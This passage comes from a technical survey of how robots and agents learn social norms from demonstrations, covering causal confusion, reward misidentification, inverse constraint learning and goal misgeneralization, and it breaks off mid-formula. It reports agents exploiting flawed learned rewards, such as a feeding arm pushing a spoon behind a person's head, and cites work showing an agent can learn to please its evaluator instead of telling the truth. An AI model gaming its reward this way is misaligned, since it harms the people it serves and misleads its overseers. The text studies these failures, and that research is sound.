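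Spencer and colleagues also repeated published experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and reported reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different kinds of network. On the standard Hopper task, cloning from 25 demonstrations scored 3,258, compared with the demonstrator's 3,554.

Spencer and colleagues are right about unlimited data, and their diagnosis suggests that a trainer can use DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator labels the situations the learner itself gets into, instead of looking for causes. But real datasets are limited, and they accept that a hidden confounder would do harm however much data there was. Agents that imitate people often face this problem, because a human may act on a quiet word or a smell that no camera records. The imitator then has to predict the action from whatever else was recorded.

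### Searching over feature masks

De Haan and colleagues tried to find the causes in MountainCar by analysing the recordings, but this failed. The previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the current one, while the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits. After they took the previous moment into account, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the previous moment already determines the car's position and speed. A standard algorithm would have concluded that none of the three was a cause, so the learner has to experiment to find the true ones.

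The repair starts from a *mask*, $G$, a list of ones and zeros marking which features a policy may use. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ masks. The brake-light case, reduced to two features, has four: pedestrian and light, pedestrian only, light only, and neither. MountainCar with its added feature has 8, Hopper has 16,384, and Pong, with its screen compressed to 30 numbers, has more than a billion.

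Training a separate policy for each mask would be hopeless, so they train one network for all of them. For each training example, the system draws a mask at random and multiplies the features by it, which sets the excluded ones to zero. The network receives the masked features together with the mask, since a zero could otherwise be a genuine reading:

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

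Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. After training, the same network can act under any mask, and what remains is to find the right one. One way is to run trial episodes:

1. Pick a mask and let the policy act under it for one episode.
2. Record the total reward, $R_G$.
3. Fit a linear model to all the episodes so far, $R_G \approx b + \sum_i w_i G_i$, which gives each feature a weight $w_i$.
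4. Draw the next mask, including features with higher weights more often, and repeat.
5. At the end, keep the features with positive weights.

The linear model makes a billion masks manageable because the search has to estimate only 30 weights for Pong. The model, however, assumes that each feature adds to the reward independently of the others.

The other way is to ask the demonstrator. The system runs the policy under random masks and picks out the situations where the policy's actions vary most from mask to mask. It then asks the demonstrator what to do in those situations and favours the masks that lead the policy to act in line with the answers. In the car, a useful question would be what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

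Using trial episodes, the search found the right features on MountainCar and Hopper and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the demonstrator's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. On Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a policy that had the same kind of compressed input but no planted number. It also improved results on Enduro.

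Expert queries closed part of the gap on MountainCar and Hopper with few questions, whereas DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect proxy for reward. In Pong, for instance, a policy could match the demonstrator on most frames and still miss the ball.

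Masking also requires *disentangled* features, where each number describes one thing. If a single number mixes the pedestrian with the light, no mask can keep one and drop the other. One experiment mixed MountainCar's three features by a random rotation. With the mixed features, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries (closer to zero is better). The Atari games required training another network to compress the screen into roughly disentangled numbers, which itself lowered the reward somewhat.

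Trial episodes are harder to use for learning norms because they need a reward that falls when the agent breaks a norm, and a designer who chose imitation may not have one. Some trials will also break the norm, which is harmless in Pong but can hurt patients in a hospital.

### Later methods and what they assume

Causal confusion has remained a problem since the 2019 benchmarks. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes robot policies that learn from camera images as vulnerable to spurious correlations. Removing the obvious correlate may lead the policy to rely on another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy copied its last velocity command, and when the developers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

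Surroundings can also mislead a robot. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with a particular background colour. The Cupid method identified the demonstrations that caused failures, and the robot succeeded 84% of the time after the data were rebalanced.

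In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) try to do without trial rewards or expert queries. They intervene only at the start of each demonstration, by putting the system in a randomly chosen state. For each feature, they then test whether any part of that starting state is statistically related both to the feature and to the demonstrator's next few actions. If no part is related to both, they mask the feature. They would mask a brake light because, before anyone has acted, it has no connection with where the pedestrian is.

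Given enough demonstrations, the method provably keeps every feature that the demonstrator uses, though it may keep some correlates too. The proof assumes that

- the causal structure stays the same over time,
- the demonstrator responds only to features that reflect the system's underlying state,
- the demonstrator reacts within a known number of steps, and
- the probabilities involved vary smoothly.

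The features must also be visible and disentangled. In two simulated control tasks, the masked policy clearly beat plain cloning. In one of them, it did worse than a policy for which a person had covered the correlate, probably because the features were imperfectly disentangled.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) instead has the demonstrator indicate what matters in the scene. Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to pick up a cup that always stands 20 cm to the right of a bowl. "Reach for the cup" and "reach 20 cm to the right of the bowl" then produce identical actions, and no number of similar demonstrations can separate them. So the teacher sticks a marker on the cup or names it aloud. The system blanks out the rest of the image and trains on what remains. It then trains a second network to extract the same features from the full image, so that the robot can later work without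 markers.

In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a block from the middle of a table after seeing demonstrations only at the sides. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL assumes that the teacher knows what matters and can point to it. A related method, *GABRIL* (2025), uses the demonstrator's gaze but is not designed to stop a policy from copying earlier actions.

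Hidden causes need different tools, because no mask can isolate a feature that the data does not contain. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, borrow the *instrumental variable* from economics. This is a quantity that is related to the policy's input but not to the hidden disturbance. Imagine copying an airline's prices when unrecorded operating costs affect both the current situation and the price. If such disturbances fade within $k$ steps, the history $h_{t-k}$ from before then is free of today's disturbance but still helps to predict today's situation. The method therefore looks for a policy whose errors average zero given that older history:

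$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\big] = 0$$

The method outperformed the other imitation methods tested on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, though its performance fell as $k$ grew from 1 to 20. It assumes that the disturbance is added to the action, which suits a price or a speed better than a choice of whether to yield. The trainer must also know $k$ or an upper limit for it, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot confirm the value.

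Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, assume more and handle longer tasks. In their example, a four-legged robot walks through a maze in the wind. The demonstrator knows which way the robot faces, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. Because of the wind, compass readings are correlated with turns in the demonstrations, and an imitator that relies on the compass walks into walls when the wind changes. An algorithm uses a causal diagram supplied by the designer to choose inputs that block the misleading paths, and in this example it leaves out the compass. Tagor et al. keep the calculation short by assuming that influences last only a few steps and that the diagram has the same structure throughout.

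In the medium-sized maze, their two methods reached the goal in 90.7% and 84.3% of runs, against 87.6% for the demonstrator. All four methods that used the compass scored zero. The difference was much smaller in the hardest task, a large maze for a humanoid robot, where the demonstrator succeeded in 7% of runs, the best causal methods in 8% and plain cloning in 5%. While the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, the methods that used the compass did about as well as the others, so testing under those conditions would not have exposed the fault. The causal methods avoided it because a person had already drawn a diagram in which the compass influences nothing.

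### An illustration: yielding to a hospital bed

In an invented example, a hospital trains a delivery robot on recordings of its porters, whose norm is to make way for patients' beds. The porters usually walk in pairs, and when a bed approaches, one steps aside and the other follows half a second later. The robot learns from recordings of the second porter. In its camera image, the bed is often small and half hidden, while the first porter is close and easy to see, so the robot learns to yield when a nearby colleague has already yielded.

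Suppose a hospital robot is trained on recordings of staff making way for beds, and it learns to yield when a nearby colleague steps aside instead of when a bed approaches. It is almost perfect on held-out recordings, where the two cues occur together. When it works alone on the night shift, it blocks every bed because no colleague is there to step aside. It also stops unnecessarily when a colleague steps aside to take a phone call. If two of these robots are side by side, neither yields because each waits for the other to yield first.

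The hospital could test whether the second porter responds to the first porter or to the bed by asking the first porter to step aside in an empty corridor. This sets the first porter's behaviour from outside, as the do-operator requires. Even if the second porter also steps aside, that may be habit. The first porter's behaviour would be a causal feature of the norm only if staff disapproved of someone who did not copy it.

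A porter could correct the robot's behaviour by marking the bed as the relevant feature, or by saying what to do when a bed approaches and no colleague is there. Trial episodes would help only if their reward fell whenever the robot blocked a bed. A reward for punctual deliveries might favour a mask that removes both the colleague and the bed from the robot's inputs. The hospital could try to learn a better reward from the same recordings, but a learned reward can contain the same confusion.

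## What happens when an agent optimises a wrong norm model

An agent that imitates strays from its training data by accident, but an agent that optimises a learned reward or norm model strays systematically, because it searches for whatever behaviour the model scores highest. Suppose a hospital's norm model scores 99 out of 100 delivery routes correctly but wrongly scores the last one, a short cut through an operating theatre, as harmless. A robot that picks routes at random takes the short cut on one trip in a hundred, while one that maximises its reward takes it on every trip. Optimisation therefore causes a distribution shift even if the building, the task and the norm stay the same.

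Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, call the result *reward misidentification*: a learned reward scores well on test data but yields bad behaviour when an agent optimises it. (In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the training reward is correct.)

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Tien and colleagues studied rewards learned from a rater's preferences between pairs of recordings, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$. The Bradley-Terry model links these choices to a reward $r$ for each step:

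$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A) = \frac{\exp R(\tau_B)}{\exp R(\tau_A) + \exp R(\tau_B)}, \qquad R(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a)$$

If the rewards in one recording total 2 and those in the other total 1, the rater should pick the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until it gives a high probability to the choices the rater made. Because each choice depends only on the difference between two totals, many different rewards for the individual steps can fit the same choices.

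The experiments used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The raters were also simulated, and in the main experiment they always chose the recording with the higher true reward. The recordings came from well-trained agents with varying amounts of random action mixed in. Comparing every pair among 324 recordings gave 52,326 preferences for each task, a number that somewhat overstates the variety of the data. The learned reward's inputs included all the information needed to calculate the true reward.

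A separate agent then trained on each learned reward for a million steps, and another trained on the true reward for comparison.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
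| Learned reward earned by the agent trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the agent trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the agents' behaviour earned far more learned reward than that of the agents that could do the task, so their failure was not due to poor training on that reward. More preference data raised success in Feeding from 0.057 with 780 preferences to 0.603 with the full set, but made little difference in the other two tasks.

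In Feeding, the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind. The true reward falls as the distance $|d|$ grows. But in almost all the recordings the spoon approaches from the front, where $d = -|d|$, so a reward that rises with $d$ fits them just as well. Both rewards are −10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, but when it is ten centimetres behind, the true reward is still −10 while the learned one is +10. The robot therefore pushed the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

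The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the recordings, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward. By spinning, the agent reached speeds that no recording contained, so even this weak correlation produced an enormous score. The learned reward had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach, and it failed only when the folded arm also spun.

In Itch Scratching, the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The learned reward never captured this combination of conditions, even with more data and a larger network. When Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched, performance improved drastically. Many norms also depend on combinations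 of conditions, such as a ban on stopping in the road that exempts taxis only in some places.

Reward learning did not fail on every task. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal has to run, the learned reward was badly wrong only with the smallest dataset. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs.

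### Distractors, noisy labels and hidden causes

In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force of the movement. The joint angles and speeds are *distractors*, inputs that do not affect the true reward. The agent performed worse the more distractors the learned reward included, and removing all of them helped greatly. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the error there came from misusing an input that does matter, so the learned reward can still make the agent move the spoon behind the head.

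Imperfect labelling made the agents behave worse without lowering the rewards' test accuracy much. One simulated rater chose between recordings at random, with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and so mislabelled just under 3% of the pairs. Another skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor. Rewards learned from either rater matched or beat the test accuracy of those learned from a perfect rater, but agents trained on them did far worse. One reward with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5% that was learned from less data. The same reversal occurred between the driving policies that were given their own recent path and those that were not.

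The third problem was a missing cause. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the learned reward, the agent's success rate in Feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so only the learned reward needed it. A norm model may therefore need sensors that the agent's task does not require.

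Tien and colleagues also tried two natural repairs. The first penalised the agent for straying from the situations in the recordings, as estimated by a second network trained to tell the recordings from the agent's own behaviour. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent found behaviour that this network misclassified. The second repair collected preferences about the agent's latest behaviour and retrained both the reward and the agent, repeating this 50 times. Test error stayed very low, but performance stayed poor. These trials were preliminary, so they count only against the simplest versions of each idea.

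### The EPIC distance

Watching an agent that has trained on a bad reward may not reveal the flaw. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, as the person wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's least preferred outcome.

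Gleave and colleagues instead compare two rewards directly, using the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. It ignores differences that never affect which behaviour is best. One is scale, since doubling every reward changes no decision. Another is *shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from situation $s$ to $s'$. Here $\Phi$ assigns a number to each situation, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The agent gains $\Phi$ on entering a situation and loses it on leaving, so the two cancel once discounting is included.

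The calculation has three steps:

1. Adjust both rewards in a standard way that cancels any shaping.
2. Choose a *coverage distribution*, which says how much weight each possible move gets, and compute the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over those moves.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

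A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. For a true reward $R$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. The catch is $K$. It must be large enough that, at every step, no move is more than $K$ times as likely under either reward's best policy as it is in the coverage distribution. If an optimised agent makes some move half the time at a given step, and that move has a weight of one in 10,000 in the coverage distribution, then $K$ is at least 5,000 and the guarantee is nearly worthless. If the move has no weight at all, there is no guarantee.

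Tien and colleagues computed the distance between the learned and true rewards both in the situations used to train the learned reward and in those an agent encountered while optimising it.

| Learned reward | Distance on the reward's training data | Distance on the agent's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect rater | 0.165 | 0.130 |
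| Feeding, noisy rater | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the agent's data. Its correlation with the true reward fell from about 0.91 on the training data to zero on the agent's, so it no longer tracked the true reward in the situations the agent reached. The noisy rater's reward shows the same reversal, but the differences are too small to explain much of the drop in performance by themselves.

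Errors from hidden causes were easier to detect. When the learned reward's inputs left out the food, its distance from the true reward was already 0.684 on the training data. Calculating any of these figures requires the true reward, which a designer has in a simulation but rarely has for a real community's norms.

### Reward confusion in a small grid world

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) planted spurious correlates on purpose, whereas the robots' correlates arose by accident. "Offline" means the reward is learned from a fixed collection of recordings, before any agent optimises it. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks in which an agent moves around a grid to reach a goal, find a door or fetch a key.

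In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. An agent that optimises for calm water can achieve it by standing still anywhere. These tasks are the same in training and testing, so calm water stops predicting success only because the agent optimises for it.

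The other three tasks do change between training and testing. In 90% of the training environments, the layout or colours follow a misleading pattern: the goal is in the same place, the correct door is in the upper wall, or the key is yellow. In testing, the goal and the door can be elsewhere and the key can be any colour.

Standard preference learning often, but not always, picked the wrong feature. On a task with water and a strip of lava, the average return over five runs was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues attribute this spread to how often the learned reward settled on the spurious goal. One designer could therefore get a faulty reward while another, following the same procedure on the same task, does not.

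Chen and colleagues propose IMPEC, a method for collecting more informative comparisons. It picks the recording whose rank would reveal most about the reward. The rater places that recording in a single ordered list, and the method infers a preference between it and every other recording in the list. On the lava task, the average return rose to 17.65 and the standard deviation fell to 1.97. When the goal's usual position was the misleading cue, the return rose from 3.51 to 7.21. Every method did poorly on the task with doors. Chen and colleagues say the statistical support is not particularly strong, and the method may be sensitive to raters' mistakes.

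### Inferring prohibitions from what people avoid

Compliant demonstrations, unlike preferences, show the learner no bad behaviour, so *inverse constraint learning* infers prohibitions from the rewards that the demonstrators passed up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who crosses the upper of two bridges to reach a goal because a lion is sitting on the lower, quicker one. The learner has never seen the lion, but it can infer that something rules out the quicker route.

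*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The learner finds the best behaviour under the prohibitions inferred so far, compares it with the demonstrations, and forbids the places that it visits and the demonstrators do not. It repeats this until its behaviour matches the demonstrations. Most methods assume that the learner already knows the task reward, because otherwise it could not tell whether an expert who detours over the upper bridge is obeying a prohibition or has some other reason, such as liking the view.

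Even with a known reward, many sets of prohibitions fit the same demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses the set that makes the demonstrations most probable. If $C$ is the set of forbidden acts and places, and a demonstration $\tau$ avoids all of them, its probability is

$$p(\tau \mid C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau))}{Z_C}$$

where $\beta$ says how reliably the demonstrator picks the most rewarding option, and $Z_C$ adds up $\exp(\beta R)$ over every permitted course of action. Forbidding something that no demonstrator did makes $Z_C$ smaller and the demonstrations more probable. Forbidding a very rewarding option makes the biggest difference, which is why an ignored short cut is good evidence of a prohibition.

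Likelihood alone favours forbidding everything that nobody happened to do. Suppose a porter has four equally good routes and takes the same one ten times. The probability of this is $(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in a million, if nothing is forbidden, and 1 if the other three routes are forbidden. The 2019 method counters this tendency by adding prohibitions one at a time, and Anwar and colleagues train a neural network with an extra term that penalises prohibitions.

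However, preferring fewer prohibitions does not determine which feature makes an act forbidden. Suppose the porters avoid a short corridor through intensive care, which is the only corridor with a green floor. "No trolleys in intensive care" and "no trolleys on green floors" are both single rules that forbid the same corridor, and they make the demonstrations equally probable. They forbid different corridors only in another building, where the laundry has a green floor and intensive care has a grey one.

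*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) takes a more cautious approach. If a demonstrator could have taken a more efficient route, that route must break a constraint. The method uses such routes to identify part of the region that is guaranteed to be forbidden and leaves the rest undetermined. In the hospital, this would establish that the corridor is off limits but not why.

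### Demonstrations of several tasks

Watching people do different things in the same place narrows down which norms they could be following. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested this in a maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalised for doing so. The learner had to infer the walls' locations from demonstrations of ten tasks, each with its own start and goal.

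A model trained on one task inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Training ten separate models and combining their outputs also failed. A single model trained on all ten tasks roughly recovered the real walls.

Kim and colleagues prove two results about when this works. To identify the constraint exactly, the learner may need as many suitably different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, which is unrealistic for all but tiny problems. The second result is a weaker guarantee that needs far fewer tasks. An agent will be about as safe as the expert on average if its new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. This guarantee doesn't cover the kind of shift that separates a correlate from the cause.

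Demonstrations of several tasks help because they cover more places. If porters deliver meals, laundry and medicine, their routes will cross many harmless areas that a model learned from one task might have forbidden. But if porters must stay out of intensive care, and it has the only green floor in the building, they will avoid green floors on every errand. A ban on green floors will then explain their routes just as well as a ban on entering intensive care.

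### Moving a constraint to a new task or robot

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, so a penalty tuned for one task may be too weak for another with larger rewards. No reward can outweigh a hard constraint, which makes hard constraints suitable for requirements such as never hitting a pedestrian, the example in the 2019 paper on maximum likelihood. However, an agent that has learned a mistaken hard constraint will follow it just as strictly in the new task.

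Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot, the Ant, which had to stay out of the region behind a certain line. They then tested the constraint on an Ant with two disabled legs and on a simple point-shaped robot with a different task. Agents using it performed as well as experts. Two simpler methods produced constraints that prevented every violation but forbade so much else that their agents earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint.

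The robots' bodies varied in this test, and so did the reward for the point robot, but the forbidden region stayed where it was. For the point robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the constraint on position alone, because the two robots had no other inputs in common. That was sensible, but it removed almost every incidental feature the constraint could have relied on.

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) first learn one overall reward from the demonstrations. They then explain as much of it as possible by the task and treat the remainder as the constraint. In their main test, a robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. They trained the method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it on new objects and new start and goal positions, where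 it succeeded up to 89.1% of the time. The success rates of most earlier methods fell sharply when the object changed. Jang and colleagues infer that the constraints those methods learned still contained parts of the original task.

In another of their tests, a robot had to keep a certain distance from a curved wall. Along any one wall, the robot's position relative to the goal largely determines its distance from the wall, so a learned constraint could depend on position instead of distance. That relationship no longer holds with new walls, so this test comes closest of these to testing for spurious correlates. However, the constraint had only three numbers as input, including the distance to the wall.

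Later work also gives the learner relevant features. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints about the order and timing of events and transfers them to new, randomly generated environments, but every method it compares receives features related to the true constraint. None of these studies gave the forbidden region a conspicuous extra feature, such as a floor colour, and then moved that feature elsewhere. They show that a learned constraint can still work after a change of body, object or wall when a person has already picked suitable inputs, but whether the learner would have picked those inputs itself remains untested.

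### When the demonstrator's limits look like the norm

A learned norm can depend as much on who gave the demonstrations as on where they gave them. For example, a driver crossing a forest may have only one rule, which is not to hit a tree. A heavy car at speed can't stop quickly, so a careful driver stays well away from the trunks. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that, under idealised conditions, the learner recovers the set of all situations from which a crash has become inevitable for that car (the "tube" in the title), rather than the trees themselves.

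A driver who must never hit a tree must also never get into a position where hitting one is inevitable. The two rules produce exactly the same driving, so no number of safe demonstrations by that driver can distinguish them.

A constraint learned from one vehicle may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile car and a sluggish one avoiding the same round obstacle, and the constraint learned from the sluggish car covered a larger area. Their analysis shows that an agile car that adopts this constraint will avoid places where it could drive safely. A constraint learned from a car that can stop or turn almost instantly is close to the true rule and transfers well to less agile cars.

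A porter pushing a heavy bed might keep three metres from a glass door, although the norm only forbids touching it. The extra margin is a spurious correlate that comes from the demonstrator's abilities. A light delivery robot that learns from this porter will also keep three metres away, and may never get down a narrow corridor with a glass door.

Demonstrators with different abilities would help. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint from each and keeping only what all the constraints forbid, though they have not yet tested this. Research on learning rewards also supports using varied demonstrators. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations by two experts are enough for a reward to transfer to any new environment if the experts' actions have sufficiently different effects. Villin, Freihaut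 and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make collecting demonstrations more efficient. Their method first collects demonstrations under each available set of conditions, then requests more under those that would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. In a hospital, this could mean asking for a recording with an empty trolley once there are enough with heavy beds.

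### Why no penalty weight corrects the ward robot

A designer cannot correct the behaviour of a robot with a wrong norm model just by raising the penalty when it breaks norms or lowering the penalty when it refuses harmless work. The robot that learned to judge by tray colour whether an item was in use shows why. Suppose it earns 10 for each item it clears away and loses $\lambda$ times the estimated probability that the item is in use. Suppose also that the designer has set $\lambda$ to 20 and that the sensor is right in both of the following cases.

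An idle item stands on a red tray. The model combines the tray and the sensor and puts the probability that it is in use at $19/28$, or about 0.68. Clearing it away would bring

$$10 - 20 \times \tfrac{19}{28} \approx -3.6$$

so the robot leaves it, although moving it is permitted. Another item is in use but stands on a white tray. The model's estimate is $9/28$, about 0.32, and the net reward is

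$$10 - 20 \times \tfrac{9}{28} \approx +3.6$$

so the robot takes it from the nurse who is using it.

The designer must lower $\lambda$ below $10 \times 28/19 \approx 14.7$ to correct the refusal, but raise it above $10 \times 28/9 \approx 31.1$ to stop the robot from taking the item in use.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Idle item on a red tray | Item in use on a white tray |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14.7 | Takes it (correct) | Takes it (wrong) |
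| Between 14.7 and 31.1 | Leaves it (wrong) | Takes it (wrong) |
| Above 31.1 | Leaves it (wrong) | Leaves it (correct) |

No weight corrects both errors, because the weight only sets how high an estimate must be before the robot refuses, and the model gives the harmless act a higher estimate than the forbidden one. A hard limit on the estimate has the same problem, since any limit that permits the harmless act also permits the forbidden one.

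These mistakes would be rare in the original ward. In the new one, where colour is random, a robot with $\lambda = 20$ clears every white tray and no red ones. Half of the items it takes are in use, but the model's average estimate of the probability that a taken item is in use is only 0.16. If the model used only the sensor, its estimates would be 0.1 for the idle item and 0.9 for the one in use, and any $\lambda$ between about 11 and 100 would give the right decision in both cases.

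## How this relates to goal misgeneralization

The ward robot took items from nurses because it followed a norm model that was wrong. Another robot might do the same even though every penalty in its training was correct. This second failure is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. The two robots may behave identically, but a better norm model would help only the first, because the second robot's policy never learned to follow one.

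### Telling the two faults apart

One robot can have both faults. Suppose nurses in a training ward always keep items in use on red trays beside the beds, and idle items on white trays on the counter. A norm model learns to judge by tray colour, and the robot trains on the model's penalties. Tray colour always matches use in this ward, so every penalty is correct. But the robot learns to clear the counter and leave the bedsides alone, which earns as much reward as attending to the trays.

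In the next ward, nurses take any tray and put it anywhere. The robot still clears the counter, which now holds four kinds of item. To locate the fault, the hospital can judge each removal by both the norm model and the true norm, which it learns by asking the nurses.

| What the robot clears from the counter | Norm model | True norm | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle item on a white tray | Permitted | Permitted | No fault shows |
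| Item in use on a white tray | Permitted | Forbidden | Norm model |
| Item in use on a red tray | Forbidden | Forbidden | Policy |
| Idle item on a red tray | Forbidden | Permitted | Both, but the errors cancel out |

A robot that obeyed the norm model perfectly would also have taken the item in use from the white tray, but it would have left the one on the red tray. If the hospital retrained the robot to obey the norm model, it would stop taking items in use from red trays, but it would also start refusing to clear idle items from those trays. If the hospital replaced the norm model but kept the robot's policy, its behavior would not change.

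*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) uses the same criterion. Behaviour caused by a badly specified reward scores well on that reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with.

A low score from the norm model is not conclusive, because the robot may lack the skill to do better, or the reward for clearing an item may outweigh the penalty. The tester should check whether another available action would have earned more training reward in total. The spinning robot arm that Tien and colleagues studied earned far more learned reward than an agent that could do the task, so its failure was reward misidentification.

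It is hard to tell whether a failure is goal misgeneralization when nobody knows how the training signal would have scored the behavior. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings, would give advice on robbing a grocery store, although its developers wanted it to be harmless. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post that accompanies a 2022 paper on the subject, explains that the raters were told to put helpfulness first, and that the developers guessed some raters would have scored such answers highly and others poorly. The post suggests asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would, the model misgeneralized. Otherwise, the training signal was at fault.

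An agent may also learn to satisfy its evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent can learn to reproduce the evaluator's verdicts rather than tell the truth, even when the evaluator made no mistakes in training. An agent could likewise learn to do whatever the norm model rates as acceptable instead of following the norm, and the difference would not show until the norm model made a mistake.

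### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

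The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent had earned as much of it by going right as by getting the coin.

Agents missed the coin far less often in testing when it was randomly placed in just 2% of training levels, and higher percentages helped further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed it somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin had some influence on them.

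A model can learn a correlate instead of the intended goal even when the correlation is imperfect. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent's *critic*, which predicted future reward, and its *actor*, which chose the moves, had learned different proxies. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no significant difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

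To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One treats it as the path of an *agent* pursuing some reward $R$, and the other as that of a *device* following some fixed rule $d$ without a goal:

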